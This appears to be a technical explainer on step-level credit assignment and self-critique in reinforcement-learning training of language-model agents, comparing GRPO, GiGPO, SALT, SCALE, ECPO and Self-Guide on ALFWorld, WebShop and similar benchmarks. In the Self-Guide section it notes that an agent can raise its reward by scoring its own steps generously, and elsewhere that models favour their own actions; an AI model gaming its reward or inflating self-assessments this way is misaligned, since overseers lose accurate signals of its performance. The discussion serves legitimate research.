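# Step-level self-critique for training long-horizon AI agents, and when to trust it

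## How language-model agents learn from rewards and critiques

A language-model agent is a large language model that acts in an environment over several steps. At each step it types a command, clicks on a page or calls a tool, then reads the result before choosing its next action. Developers train such agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. For many tasks the only score is an outcome reward, a single number given at the end, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. In step-level self-critique, the model also judges each of its own steps, and training uses those judgements, which is meant to provide more information from each attempt.

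A step, which some papers call a "turn", is one action and the observation the environment returns. A trajectory, or rollout, is the full record of one attempt. The model being trained is called the policy because it is a rule that gives each possible next action a probability.

### A failed attempt at heating an egg

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) uses templates to generate tasks for a text game set in simulated homes. One example is "heat some egg and put it in diningtable". A prompt in *ARLArena* (2026), a study of stable agent training, describes a suitable kitchen with thirteen cabinets, a countertop, a fridge, a microwave and a dining table. The sensible route is to find the egg, pick it up, go to the microwave, heat the egg, go to the table and put it down.

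An invented agent does worse. At step 1 it checks its inventory and learns that it is carrying nothing, which was already clear. At step 2 it walks to the countertop, and at step 3 it takes the egg. It then goes to the fridge, opens it, and puts the egg inside at step 6. It spends the remaining steps opening cabinets. The game ends at its 50-step limit with a reward of 0.

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a similar cooking game in *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* and found that models judged the useless inventory check positive 81% of the time.

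### From a reward to a change in the model

Training tries to raise the expected reward, J. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give the standard estimate of its gradient, the direction in which to move the model's weights:

∇J = E[ Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ in state sₜ, where the state is the task plus what the agent has done and seen so far. ∇ log π is the direction in which changing the weights makes that action more probable. Aₜ is the advantage, which measures how much better the action did than a baseline. The sum runs over the steps of a trajectory, and E averages over many trajectories. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and a larger advantage in either direction produces a larger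 update.

Everything then hangs on where Aₜ comes from. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network to predict the reward still to come and uses that prediction as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), raises two objections. The second network is typically about as large as the policy, which costs memory and computation. And the reward usually arrives only at the last token, the last word fragment of the output, which makes it hard to train a predictor that is accurate everywhere before that. GRPO drops the predictor. It samples a group of attempts at the same task and compares them with one another:

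A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the agent attempts the egg task eight times and succeeds twice. The group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages grow when nearly all attempts fail or nearly all succeed, because the standard deviation is then small. For example, a single success in eight attempts would get +2.65.

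Every step of a trajectory receives the same number. *StraTA* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this as broadcasting the trajectory's reward to all of its actions. In the failed attempt, checking the inventory, taking the egg and putting it in the fridge all get −0.58, even though any successful attempt also has to take the egg. If one of the two successful attempts opened with an inventory check, that check gets +1.73.

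Giving every step in an attempt the same credit can still teach an agent which steps help. Over many attempts, taking the egg appears more often in successes than in failures, so training reinforces it on average. The noise in uniform credit averages out with more data, although this can take a very large amount when trajectories are long and successes are rare. A judge that overrates inventory checks makes the same mistake every time, so more data doesn't correct it.

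GRPO also keeps two limits from earlier practice on how far the policy moves. Clipping stops an update from pushing a token's probability further in the favoured direction once it has changed by more than a set ratio. Xue and colleagues let the ratio of new to old probability range from 0.8 to 1.28. The second limit is a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Neither limit helps distinguish good steps from bad ones.

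### Credit assignment

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each step contributed to the outcome. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on it and describes the typical failure, in which an agent makes one bad tool call at turn 3 and training penalises the dozens of sound actions that follow as heavily as the mistake. There is also the problem of working out which tokens within a turn mattered.

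Ideally, each step would be judged by its advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the expected reward from state s and Q(s, a) is the expected reward after taking action a there. In the egg example, using made-up figures, the agent succeeds a quarter of the time from the start, so V is 0.25. V drops very slightly after the inventory check, because one of the fifty steps is gone. It rises to 0.40 once the agent has the egg, falls to 0.10 when the egg is in the fridge, and reaches 0 at the step limit. The advantages are therefore about 0 for the check, +0.15 for fetching the egg, −0.30 for the detour to the fridge, and −0.10 for the wandering afterwards.

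These add up to −0.25, which is the outcome minus the starting value. The sum must equal this difference in a game where the same action always has the same effect. Credit assignment then means dividing −0.25 among fifty steps. GRPO also starts from −0.25, since the group mean estimates the starting value, but it assigns the whole amount, rescaled, to each step.

Even the ideal credit for a step depends on which action it is compared with and what the agent does afterwards. Putting the egg in the fridge is a bad step compared with going to the microwave, but a much milder mistake compared with losing the egg in a random cabinet. It is also reversible, so an agent that usually notices and takes the egg out again would lose little. Zhang states formally that a different reference action, or a different policy for the rest of the episode, defines a different quantity. He warns against combining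 causal contribution, predictive value and plausibility into one unspecified scalar called credit. This warning matters for self-critique, because the model often judges how plausible a step seems, while training treats that judgement as a measure of the step's contribution.

### Values, process rewards, critiques and revisions

Papers on agent training use four kinds of signal that are easy to confuse, partly because one can often turn into another. The examples below show each signal at step 6, when the egg goes into the fridge.

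| Signal | What it is | For step 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Value estimate | Expected success from the present state | 0.10 |
| Process reward | A number attached to one step | −1 |
| Critique | A judgement of the step, often with reasons | "Wrong: the task needs a hot egg and a fridge cools it." |
| Revision | A corrected action | Go to the microwave |

A value estimate measures how good the agent's situation is, regardless of which steps led to it. Late in the failed attempt, the value is low at every step, even sensible ones such as going back to the fridge. Subtracting the value before a step from the value after it gives a process reward, which measures how much that step improved or worsened the situation.

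Process rewards can come from a subtraction of this kind, a rule in the environment, a separately trained scoring model, or the agent itself. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO that uses a scoring model. This version normalises the step scores across the whole group and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from that point on, so steps in one trajectory can have different advantages.

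Converting a critique into a numerical reward discards the detail in its text. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a short assessment of its progress before each action. The method, Self-Guide, then maps positive, neutral and negative assessments to +0.1, 0 and −0.1. A negative assessment, such as the sentence about hot eggs and fridges, becomes −0.1 in the reward, but its words remain in the conversation and can still influence the next action.

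A revision may come without an explanation, and it does not prove that the original action was wrong, since two routes to the microwave may be equally good. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use a critic that labels each step correct or incorrect and, for each incorrect step, also writes a critique and a corrected action. They can then train on the critique alone, the correction alone, or both. A critic can get one of these outputs right and another wrong. It may rightly reject the fridge but then send the agent to the toaster, or give the right label for a bad reason.

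### What counts as self-critique

In step-level self-critique, the same model that took a step also judges it. The judgement may be a label, a text, a citation that points to particular steps or evidence, or a probability. The critic counts as the same model if it uses the agent's weights or an earlier copy of them. It need not share the agent's conversation or information, and in practice critics differ in how much of each they share.

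| Method | Critic's weights | Where the critique happens | Information the agent lacked when it acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Guide, by Wang and colleagues | The policy's, changing as it trains | In the agent's own conversation, mid-task | None |
| StraTA, by Xue and colleagues | The policy's, changing as it trains | In a separate prompt after the episode | The later actions |
| HCAPO, by Tan and colleagues | The policy's, changing as it trains | In a rescoring of the action after the episode | The successful final state |
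| CAFT, by Zeng and colleagues, with one model in both roles | A copy from before the fine-tuning | In a separate prompt after the episode | Reference actions and evaluation criteria |

HCAPO critiques an action by putting the successful ending into the prompt and computing the probability the model then assigns to the action it took. In *StraTA*, the critique is a list of the steps that neither followed the agent's plan nor advanced the task. Hindsight can also be partial. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Observation-Calibrated Self-Distillation* (2026) includes an ALFWorld prompt that rescores an action using the next two observations, which show that the egg is in the fridge but not how the episode ended.

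A hindsight critique is one made after the event. Privileged information is anything the critic knows that the acting agent does not, such as a reference answer. A critic with a separate prompt can also lack information that the agent has. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), an ALFWorld agent may call a critic up to three times per task. The agent's instructions list what the critic sees: the task, the environment actions, the current observation, the admissible actions and earlier reviews. The list does not include the agent's own reasoning.

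An agent that critiques its own steps mid-task can make different mistakes from a frozen copy of the same weights that critiques them in a fresh conversation with the reference actions, so good results with one are weak evidence about the other. Suppose the agent put the egg in the fridge because it misread the task. If it critiques that step mid-task, the misreading is still in its context, and it is likely to repeat it. Models also often rate the same action more favourably when it appears in their own turn of the conversation, a tendency that *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) measures. The frozen copy only has to notice that the reference says "microwave", so it could easily be right where the agent is wrong. But it could also reject a workable route because it differs from the reference.

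### The test environments

ALFWorld, the household game from the egg example, is one of four environments that recur in this literature. It has six types of task, with 3,553 training tasks and two test sets of 140 and 134 tasks. The smaller test set uses rooms absent from training. *Multi²* (2026) describes the game's feedback as sparse because only completing the full instruction counts as success.

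*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) simulates ten connected locations where an agent carries out 30 elementary-school science tasks, such as testing whether a metal fork conducts electricity. The agent can take 25 types of action. Its score rises from 0 to 1 as it meets subgoals, so a failed attempt can still receive partial credit.

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a simulated online store with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written shopping instructions. The agent carries out an instruction by searching, clicking and finally buying a product. It receives a reward between 0 and 1 only when it buys, based on how many of the requested attributes and options the product has and whether the price fits the request. An attempt counts as a success only if the reward is 1.

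*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pairs 830 hard research questions with a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents, so that every agent searches the same material instead of the changing live web. A language model checks the final answer against a reference answer. In the original tests, GPT-5 made more than 20 searches per question on average.

The first three environments are old for this field, and papers set them up differently. With the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, plain GRPO solves 77.6% of ALFWorld tasks according to Tan and colleagues, 79.3% according to Xue and colleagues and 83.6% in the Self-Guide experiments. On WebShop the figures are 66.1%, 71.5% and 65.6%, in the same order. Xue and colleagues also give larger rewards for quick successes during training, and they stop ScienceWorld episodes after 20 steps, where the original experiments allowed 100. A five-point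 gain over a baseline in the same paper may be real, but differences in set-up could account for all of a five-point gain over another paper's baseline.

BrowseComp-Plus is more uniform, and *CORE* (2026) still used its original questions and documents in November 2026. BrowseComp-Plus is also far harder for the small models used to test most of these methods. *CAFE* (2026), which trains search agents together with the feedback they receive, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's exact-match score from 4.4% to 7.7%.

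## Deciding whether outcome rewards are too sparse

Training on self-critiques takes extra computation and adds a new source of error, so it makes sense only where outcome rewards alone aren't enough. On long tasks, every attempt in a group may fail, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. Or a successful attempt may take so many steps that its reward gives little indication of which ones mattered.

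### How often a whole group fails

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, the agent gets each one right with probability 0.95, and one wrong step ruins the attempt. The agent then succeeds with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%. In a group of eight attempts, all eight fail with probability (1 − 0.077)⁸, or about 53%. When they all fail, every advantage in the group is zero, so the agent learns nothing from more than half of its attempts. If the task takes 20 steps, the agent succeeds 36% of the time and all eight attempts fail in only 3% of groups.

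| Chance of getting each step right | Steps | Success rate | Groups of eight with no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 20 | 12% | 35% |
| 0.90 | 50 | 0.5% | 96% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 36% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 50 | 7.7% | 53% |
| 0.99 | 20 | 82% | 20% |
| 0.99 | 50 | 61% | 2% |

At a per-step success rate of 0.99 and 20 steps, the groups with no signal are those in which all eight attempts succeed, which also leaves nothing to compare. Whether a group gives a signal therefore depends on the overall success rate, and length matters because it lowers that rate. Larger groups help, but slowly. In the 50-step example at 0.95, reducing the share of groups without a success to 3% would take about 44 attempts per task.

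These figures assume that steps succeed independently and with equal probability, that every step is necessary, that the agent never recovers from a mistake, and that all tasks are equally hard. Real agents recover from some mistakes, which makes the figures too pessimistic. But they are too optimistic when difficulty is uneven. If half the tasks are impossible and the agent solves the other half 15.4% of the time, its average success rate is still 7.7%, but 63% of groups contain no success.

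Outcome-only training can work even when the model rarely succeeds at first. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) report in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct solves 4.1% of ALFWorld tasks with prompting alone and 72.8% after training with GRPO. At a 4.1% success rate, about 72% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success, but the remaining groups were evidently enough to get training started. Much longer tasks leave fewer successes to learn from. Zhang puts agent trajectories at 10 to more than 100 turns, and at 100 steps the same calculation gives a 0.6% success rate, with 95% of groups containing no success.

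### One success in eight

In the 50-step example, about three quarters of the groups with any success have exactly one. In those groups, every step of the successful run gets an advantage of about +2.65, and every step of the seven failed runs gets about −0.38.

In the egg task, the successful attempt and one of the seven failures opened with a useless inventory check. The successful attempt and five of the failures took the egg. Summed across attempts, the advantage is 2.65 − 0.38 = +2.27 for the inventory check and 2.65 − 5 × 0.38, or about +0.76, for taking the egg. Training on this group therefore reinforces the useless step three times as strongly as the necessary one. If all seven failures had taken the egg, the total for that step would be zero.

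Attempts often mix useful and useless steps. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) measured this early in ALFWorld training, with groups of eight attempts and a limit of 50 steps per attempt. About 22.0% of the steps in failed attempts made progress on the task, and about 65.3% of the steps in successful attempts did not. At those rates, in a group with one 20-step success and seven failures that ran to the limit, GRPO would reinforce about 13 useless steps and discourage about 77 useful ones.

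### Why longer tasks make noisier updates

GRPO multiplies the ∇ log π term of every step in a trajectory by the same advantage. If only one of the T steps affects the outcome, its term is the useful part of the update. The other T − 1 terms average out to zero over many attempts because the outcome doesn't depend on those steps, but in any single attempt they add noise to the update.

The variances of these terms add, so the typical size of the noise grows roughly with the square root of T, while the useful part stays the same size. Going from 20 steps to 50 makes the noise about 1.6 times as large, and averaging it back down to the 20-step level takes 2.5 times as many attempts. The ideal advantage for the irrelevant steps is zero, which would remove their terms.

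This calculation assumes every step's term is the same size, but according to *Harnessing Uncertainty* by Wang, Liu and colleagues, the terms are larger where the policy is less certain. Exploratory actions can therefore cause large, noisy updates, while confident correct actions cause small ones.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Several methods produce step-level credit from outcomes alone, with no critique. They are the baselines that a self-critique has to beat.

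Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO, uses the fact that attempts at the same task often pass through the same state, such as the same page of search results. It collects all the visits to a state, looks at what the agent did on each visit, and compares the rewards that followed. Each visit's return G is the later reward, discounted a little for every step it took to arrive. The step's advantage is then

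A = A_attempt + ω × (G − mean G at this state) / (standard deviation of G at this state)

where A_attempt is the usual GRPO advantage and ω is set to 1.

The paper illustrates this with a WebShop example. One attempt clicks the wrong item, goes back to the results page, clicks the right item and succeeds. Another clicks through to the next page and fails. Suppose the purchase takes one more step after the right click and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.95. The returns are then 0.95 for clicking the right item, 0.86 for the wrong item and 0 for the next page, which gives step-level advantages of about +0.81, +0.60 and −1.41. This ranks the three actions correctly, but clicking the wrong item still gets substantial credit because the agent recovered from it.

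With the 1.5B model, GiGPO raised success from GRPO's 72.8% to 86.7% on ALFWorld and from 56.8% to 65.0% on WebShop. With the 7B model, success rose from 77.6% to 90.8% on ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 72.8% on WebShop. GiGPO's extra arithmetic took about half a second in a training iteration of roughly six minutes. The method relies on states recurring, and reduces to GRPO if none do. More than 65% of ALFWorld states recurred throughout training, partly because weak agents move in loops.

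Feng and colleagues also found that dividing by the standard deviation could hurt performance on difficult tasks. Without the division, WebShop success rose to 67.4% with the smaller model and 75.2% with the larger one.

*SALT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) matches whole transitions instead of states. When several attempts take the same action from the same state and reach the same next state, SALT replaces their GRPO advantages for that step with the average. Steps that appear in only one attempt keep their original advantage. In the egg group, if all six attempts that took the egg did so from matching states, each would get about +0.13 for that step, whereas GRPO gives one of them +2.65 and the other five −0.38 each.

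Averaging leaves the total the same, since six times 0.13 is about 0.76. If the six responses were identical word for word and had identical contexts, averaging would not change the summed update, except through clipping. Averaging matters because attempts usually reach the same command through different written reasoning, and SALT stops training from rewarding one version and penalising the others.

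SALT raised GRPO's ALFWorld success from 81.8% to 85.2% with the 1.5B model and from 72.5% to 77.8% with the 7B model. Its GRPO baseline for the 1.5B model is nine points higher than the one Feng and colleagues report, so SALT and GiGPO can't be ranked by comparing the two papers' results. SALT depends on a good definition of "the same state". The experiments treated two states as the same if their last three actions and observations matched. Requiring only the last one to match merged steps that were really different, and SALT then did worse than plain GRPO. When the last five had to match, there were so few repeats that the benefit nearly disappeared.

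Exact matching fails when actions and observations are free text. In AppWorld, an agent operates nine simulated consumer apps through their programming interfaces. Li and colleagues had to treat two AppWorld states as equal when their embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the text, were similar enough. Success on the ordinary test tasks still rose from 61.5% to 66.2%.

*Back to the Definition* (2026) points out that SALT cannot adjust the credit of an action that appears only once. Cheng and colleagues' GraphGPO partly solves this by joining all the attempts into one map of states and measuring how far each state is from success. A step in a failed attempt can then earn credit for reaching a state from which another attempt succeeded. GraphGPO still needs a shared starting state, because it compares the different moves available from the same state.

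### Predicting success with a learned critic

A critic is a network that predicts how well an attempt will end, so it can score a step even in a state that no other attempt visited. But its predictions can be inaccurate. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) reran tasks from the same point with different actions to test the critics that ordinary PPO trains. In ALFWorld and WebShop, the further a decision was from the end of the task, the less often the critic ranked two actions correctly. It did barely better than chance on the most distant decisions, where an outcome reward helps least.

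Their method, SCALE, keeps PPO's prediction of future reward and adds a second output, p, the probability that the agent will eventually complete the task. Training fits p at every step to the final result, success or failure. A step's credit starts from the change in this prediction, δₜ = pₜ₊₁ − pₜ, and includes later changes with shrinking weight:

credit = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

The choice of λ can change whether a step gets positive or negative credit. In the failed egg attempt, p rises from 0.25 to 0.40 when the agent takes the egg, so λ = 0 gives that step +0.15. With λ = 1, the step gets the sum of this change and all later ones, which is the outcome minus the starting prediction, or 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The step is therefore penalized for everything that went wrong later. A small λ separates the steps better but relies more on the critic being right about each one.

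SCALE also checks how accurate the critic is before using it. It multiplies the success credit by a weight between 0 and 1, the product of two accuracy measures. The first compares the critic's mean squared error with that of always predicting the average success rate. The second is the share of the variation in outcomes that the critic's predictions explain. If a quarter of attempts succeed, always predicting 25% gives an error of 0.1875. An unbiased critic with an error of 0.15 scores 0.2 on both measures, so SCALE multiplies the success credit by only 0.04.

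With Qwen2.5-7B, SCALE reached 97.4% on ALFWorld and 66.5% on ScienceWorld, compared with 90.8% and 53.4% for GiGPO. The ALFWorld figures for GRPO and GiGPO match Feng and colleagues' published results on every task type, so they may have been copied rather than rerun, and some of the gap may come from differences in set-up. On the multi-step tool-calling tasks of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), SCALE with Qwen3-8B averaged 51.75%, GiGPO 47.25% and PPO 36.25%. SCALE doesn't need repeated states, but it needs a second network and enough successes for that network to learn to recognise them.

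### Using the policy's own uncertainty

GACA, the method in *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses the probabilities that the policy assigned to its own words. It computes the average surprise per token of each response, which is high when the model wrote something it considered unlikely, and divides by the average for the trajectory. The result, c, is 1 for a typical step. GACA then mixes the attempt-level advantage with GiGPO's step-level one:

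A = (1 − w) × A_attempt + w × A_step, where w = min(0.5 + 0.25c, 1)

In GACA, a typical step gets three quarters of its credit from the step-level comparison, and a step twice as surprising as average gets all its credit from that comparison. The reasoning is that an unsure policy tends to try different actions, and the choice between them is more likely to affect the outcome. Surprise determines how much credit comes from the comparison but not whether the step was good, so GACA differs from a self-critique even though both use the model's own probabilities.

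On ALFWorld with the 1.5B model, GACA had a success rate of 96.88%, compared with 93.05% for the best fixed mix. Shuffling the surprise scores among the steps of each trajectory cut success to 88.54%, so it matters which steps get which weights. This evidence is limited, because GACA's result comes from one training run, evaluated three times on 128 tasks at its best checkpoint, and its lead over the best fixed mix amounts to about five tasks. GACA needs almost no extra computation, but it still relies on matching states for the step-level half of its credit.

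### When finer credit is worse credit

Step-level credit divides the same few outcomes among many more comparisons, so each comparison rests on less evidence. This lowered scores in some of the experiments above. With groups of four, SALT did slightly worse than GRPO. In the GACA experiments, step-level credit alone reached 84.60%, compared with 85.94% for attempt-level credit alone. When Liu and colleagues cut SCALE's success credit down to the immediate change in p, the BFCL score fell to 39.75%, below the 46.25% they got with no success credit.

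*When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem in GiGPO to rare actions that happen to succeed. In its example, eight attempts pass through the same state. Seven take action A, and six of them succeed. One takes action B and succeeds. The mean reward is 0.875, and if delay is ignored, each success gets a step-level advantage of +0.38 and the single failure gets −2.65. The advantages for A therefore add up to −0.38, while B's is +0.38. The update moves the policy away from A and towards B, even though B has been tried only once.

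The share of states where the evidence is this uneven rose from 9% to 28% during training. As the policy comes to choose one action most of the time, the alternatives appear only once or twice. A more capable agent also recovers from more of its mistakes, so a poor action is more likely to be followed by success.

Most of this is noise, though Li and colleagues call it a bias. Suppose A works 90% of the time and B 60%. If seven attempts use A and one uses B, B comes out ahead about 31% of the time. But B's penalty for failing is much larger than its credit for succeeding, and over many such groups its average advantage is about −0.70, which is correctly negative. These errors would eventually average out, unlike a critic's consistent preference for B, but training updates the policy after every batch, long before that happens.

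Their remedy, Evidence-Calibrated Policy Optimization (ECPO), pulls the estimate for each action towards the average for the state:

adjusted return = (n × action's mean return + 2 × state's mean return) / (n + 2)

where n is the number of times the attempts took the action. With n = 1, B's lead over the average shrinks to a third. ECPO also gives less weight to states where repeats of the same action had very different results, since the action then explains little of the outcome.

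With the 1.5B model and groups of eight attempts, ECPO raised GiGPO's success rate from 87.5% to 92.7% on ALFWorld and from 64.6% to 71.9% on WebShop. With the 7B model, the ALFWorld gain was only 1.1 points. Larger groups also helped. GiGPO alone rose from 71.9% with groups of four to 90.6% with groups of ten, and ECPO added four to five points at each group size.

It is less clear that restraining lucky actions explains these gains. After the adjustment, ECPO divides by the spread between the actions, which scales the differences back up and, in the example of A and B, gives B +1.34. The weight for inconsistent results should then reduce that to about 0.03, but in the experiments Li and colleagues didn't let the weight fall below 0.5 for eligible states from step 7 onwards. With that minimum, B would get +0.67, more than the +0.38 it gets from GiGPO. But they report that the adjustment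 reduced the standard deviation of step-level advantages by 28% to 40%, so it may help in more typical states.

### What outcome-only training improves

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that training on outcomes mostly improves something other than the reliability of each step. The calculation at the start of this section treats success as a run of correct steps, which would lead us to expect each step to become more reliable.

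Researchers compared Qwen3-4B before and after GRPO training by sampling 16 actions from each version in the same states. They could score single actions reliably in two environments. FrozenLake is a grid puzzle small enough to compute the exact value of every move, assuming perfect play afterwards. In DeepCoder-MT, a multi-turn programming task, they used the share of unit tests that the code passed. The trained model chose better in only 42.8% of FrozenLake states and 46.8% of DeepCoder-MT states. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331, while the average score of single steps fell by 0.097.

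The trained model handled mistakes better than the original model. When the researchers inserted a wrong action just before the comparison, the trained model chose better in 65.7% of FrozenLake states and 67.3% of DeepCoder-MT states. From there, it solved 51.3% of the FrozenLake tasks, compared with 38.6% for the original model. Its advantage also grew as an attempt went on.

Recovery takes extra steps, so the gains depended on having enough steps. With the full allowance, the trained model solved 72.4% of FrozenLake tasks in at least one of eight tries, compared with 61.6% for the original model. With a quarter of the allowance, the trained model was slightly behind, at 28.7% compared with 30.3%. On DeepCoder-MT, it went from 10.7 points ahead to 4.8 points behind.

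Step-level credit only partly fixed this. On FrozenLake, GiGPO and PPO both reached about 38% with a quarter of the steps, and rewards based on the exact value of each move also helped. On BFCL, where nobody can compute exact values, GRPO, GiGPO and PPO all scored between 2.5% and 4.2% under the same restriction.

A simpler change did better there. Zhu and colleagues kept the outcome reward but varied the step limit during training, from a tenth of the full limit upwards, and told the agent how many steps it had left. GRPO then reached 8.5% on BFCL and 37.6% on FrozenLake with a quarter of the full limit, and did slightly better than before with the full limit. An agent that makes poor single-step decisions therefore does not necessarily need step-level rewards, let alone self-critique.

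Single-step scores can also undervalue failed steps that help the agent later. For example, a program that fails its tests can reveal a bug that the agent fixes in its next attempt. A critic that marks down every imperfect step could discourage this trial and error, which provides much of the benefit of outcome training.

### When outcome rewards are enough

The simplest check is to run the untrained agent eight times on each of a sample of tasks and count how many of these groups of eight contain both successes and failures. If the agent solves each task between 25% and 75% of the time, at least 90% of groups will be mixed. That share falls to 57% at a 10% success rate and 34% at 5%.

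When every attempt in a group fails, GiGPO, SALT and GACA help little because they only redistribute differences between outcomes, and there are none to redistribute. Small penalties for invalid commands, which several of these experiments use, can create differences between failures, but they teach the agent only to write valid commands. SCALE can still give credit in such a group if its critic has learned from successes on other tasks, and a self-critique could do the same. Larger groups, easier starting tasks and partial credit for subgoals are alternatives that don't rely on a model's judgement.

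When groups contain both successful and failed attempts but learning is slow, the number of steps and the cost of attempts matter more. On short tasks, irrelevant steps add only modest noise, and Zhang notes that giving every part of a short trajectory the same credit is crude but works. On longer tasks with recurring states, GiGPO is the first method to try because it adds almost no overhead.

Outcome rewards are enough when most groups of attempts include both successes and failures, you can run enough attempts to average out the noise, and the agent will have spare steps to recover from its mistakes once deployed. They are a poor fit for tasks where one wrong action, such as making a payment or deleting a database, can't be undone, unless the training environment counts that action as a failure and the agent makes the mistake often enough in training to learn from it.

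## Adding the agent's own step scores to the reward

The simplest way to train on self-critique is to have the agent score each of its steps and add the scores to the outcome reward. These scores can differ even when every attempt in a group fails, so the agent can still learn from that group, which GiGPO and SALT don't allow. But the agent can also raise its reward by scoring itself generously, so the size of the scores and how they are combined with the outcome reward matter a lot.

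### How Self-Guide works

In Self-Guide, Wang and colleagues use each score twice, first to help the agent choose its next action and later as a reward. At every step, the model first receives a rating prompt with the task, the first observation and the history so far. It writes one line of reasoning and labels the latest step positive, neutral or negative. A second prompt then gives the model this reasoning and label and asks for the next action. In the egg task, the agent would read its criticism of putting the egg in the fridge before choosing step 7, so it could take the egg out again.

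The rating prompt defines a positive step as one that clearly brings the task closer to completion or gathers "necessary information later used to advance". The agent has to guess whether the information will be used, because it rates the step before the later steps happen. Negative steps waste time, undo progress, contradict earlier steps or leave the agent stuck. Neutral steps neither clearly help nor clearly harm.

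The reward for the whole attempt is

R = R_env + λ × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

where R_env is the outcome reward, each r is +0.1, 0 or −0.1 depending on the label, and λ is a weight that changes during training. A training run consists of 100 updates to the model. For the first 40, λ is zero, so the labels guide the agent's actions but earn nothing. It rises to 1 between updates 40 and 50, stays there until update 70, and falls back towards zero by update 80. The late start gives the model time to learn to write useful labels. The final decline is there because the labels can pull training away from the real goal, and Wang and colleagues want the finished agent to answer to the outcome reward.

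GRPO then treats R like any other reward, computing one total per attempt and applying one advantage to all its steps. So although the agent labels individual steps, Self-Guide doesn't give step-level credit. A negative label for the fridge lowers the attempt's total by 0.1, which counts against taking the egg as much as against putting it in the fridge. The labels do help distinguish attempts, since a failed attempt that got the egg as far as the microwave can now score higher than one that wandered between cabinets.

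The same advantage applies to the labels, since the model writes them during the attempt. When an attempt full of praise gets a positive advantage, training makes the model more likely to repeat both the actions and the praise. The reward does not measure whether the labels are correct.

### Guidance accounts for most of the gain

Wang and colleagues trained three models with plain GRPO, with guidance but no reward for the labels, and with both guidance and that reward. The table gives success rates in percent.

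| Environment | Model | GRPO | Guidance only | Guidance and reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-1.7B | 72.7 | 81.3 | 89.8 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-4B | 86.7 | 91.4 | 96.9 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.6 | 92.2 | 95.3 |
| ScienceWorld | Qwen3-1.7B | 42.6 | 49.3 | 52.1 |
| ScienceWorld | Qwen3-4B | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.0 |
| ScienceWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B | 32.0 | 49.2 | 56.3 |
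| WebShop | Qwen3-4B | 71.9 | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6 | 76.6 | 80.5 |

On average, guidance adds 8.2 points and the reward another 4.1, so two thirds of the improvement comes from reading the critique while acting. Guidance requires an extra model call at every step, including after deployment.

The reward helped in all nine comparisons, which would happen about one time in 512 if it made no difference. The individual gains are less certain. Every ALFWorld and WebShop figure in the table matches a whole number of successes out of 128, so the tests probably used 128 tasks. If so, the 0.8-point gain for Qwen3-4B on WebShop is a single task, and the 7.1-point gain for Qwen3-1.7B is nine tasks, only slightly more than the standard error of about 6 points.

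The gain from guidance could also come simply from the extra reasoning the agent writes about its situation before each action, rather than from good judgement. The training experiments include no comparison with an equal amount of other reasoning, so they don't rule this out.

Guidance also helped before any training, raising Qwen3-4B from 20.3% to 58.6% on ALFWorld but only from 11.3% to 17.6% on WebShop. It also changed how the untrained models failed. In ALFWorld, the share of failed attempts in which the agent got stuck repeating an action fell from 90.0% to 38.5%. In WebShop, the share in which it bought a product without selecting any of the required attributes fell from 69.1% to 21.6%. However, the share in which it issued the same search at least three times rose from 17.5% to 67.8%. The critique discouraged careless purchases but didn't help the agent find the right product, and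 an agent that never buys anything in WebShop gets no reward.

There is some evidence that the guidance improves during training. Wang and colleagues froze the acting model at update 40 of a WebShop run and gave it guidance from three stages of training. Its success rate was 18.0% with guidance from update 10, 25.0% from update 40 and 27.0% from update 80. These results measure how much the guidance helped the agent, not how often the labels were right.

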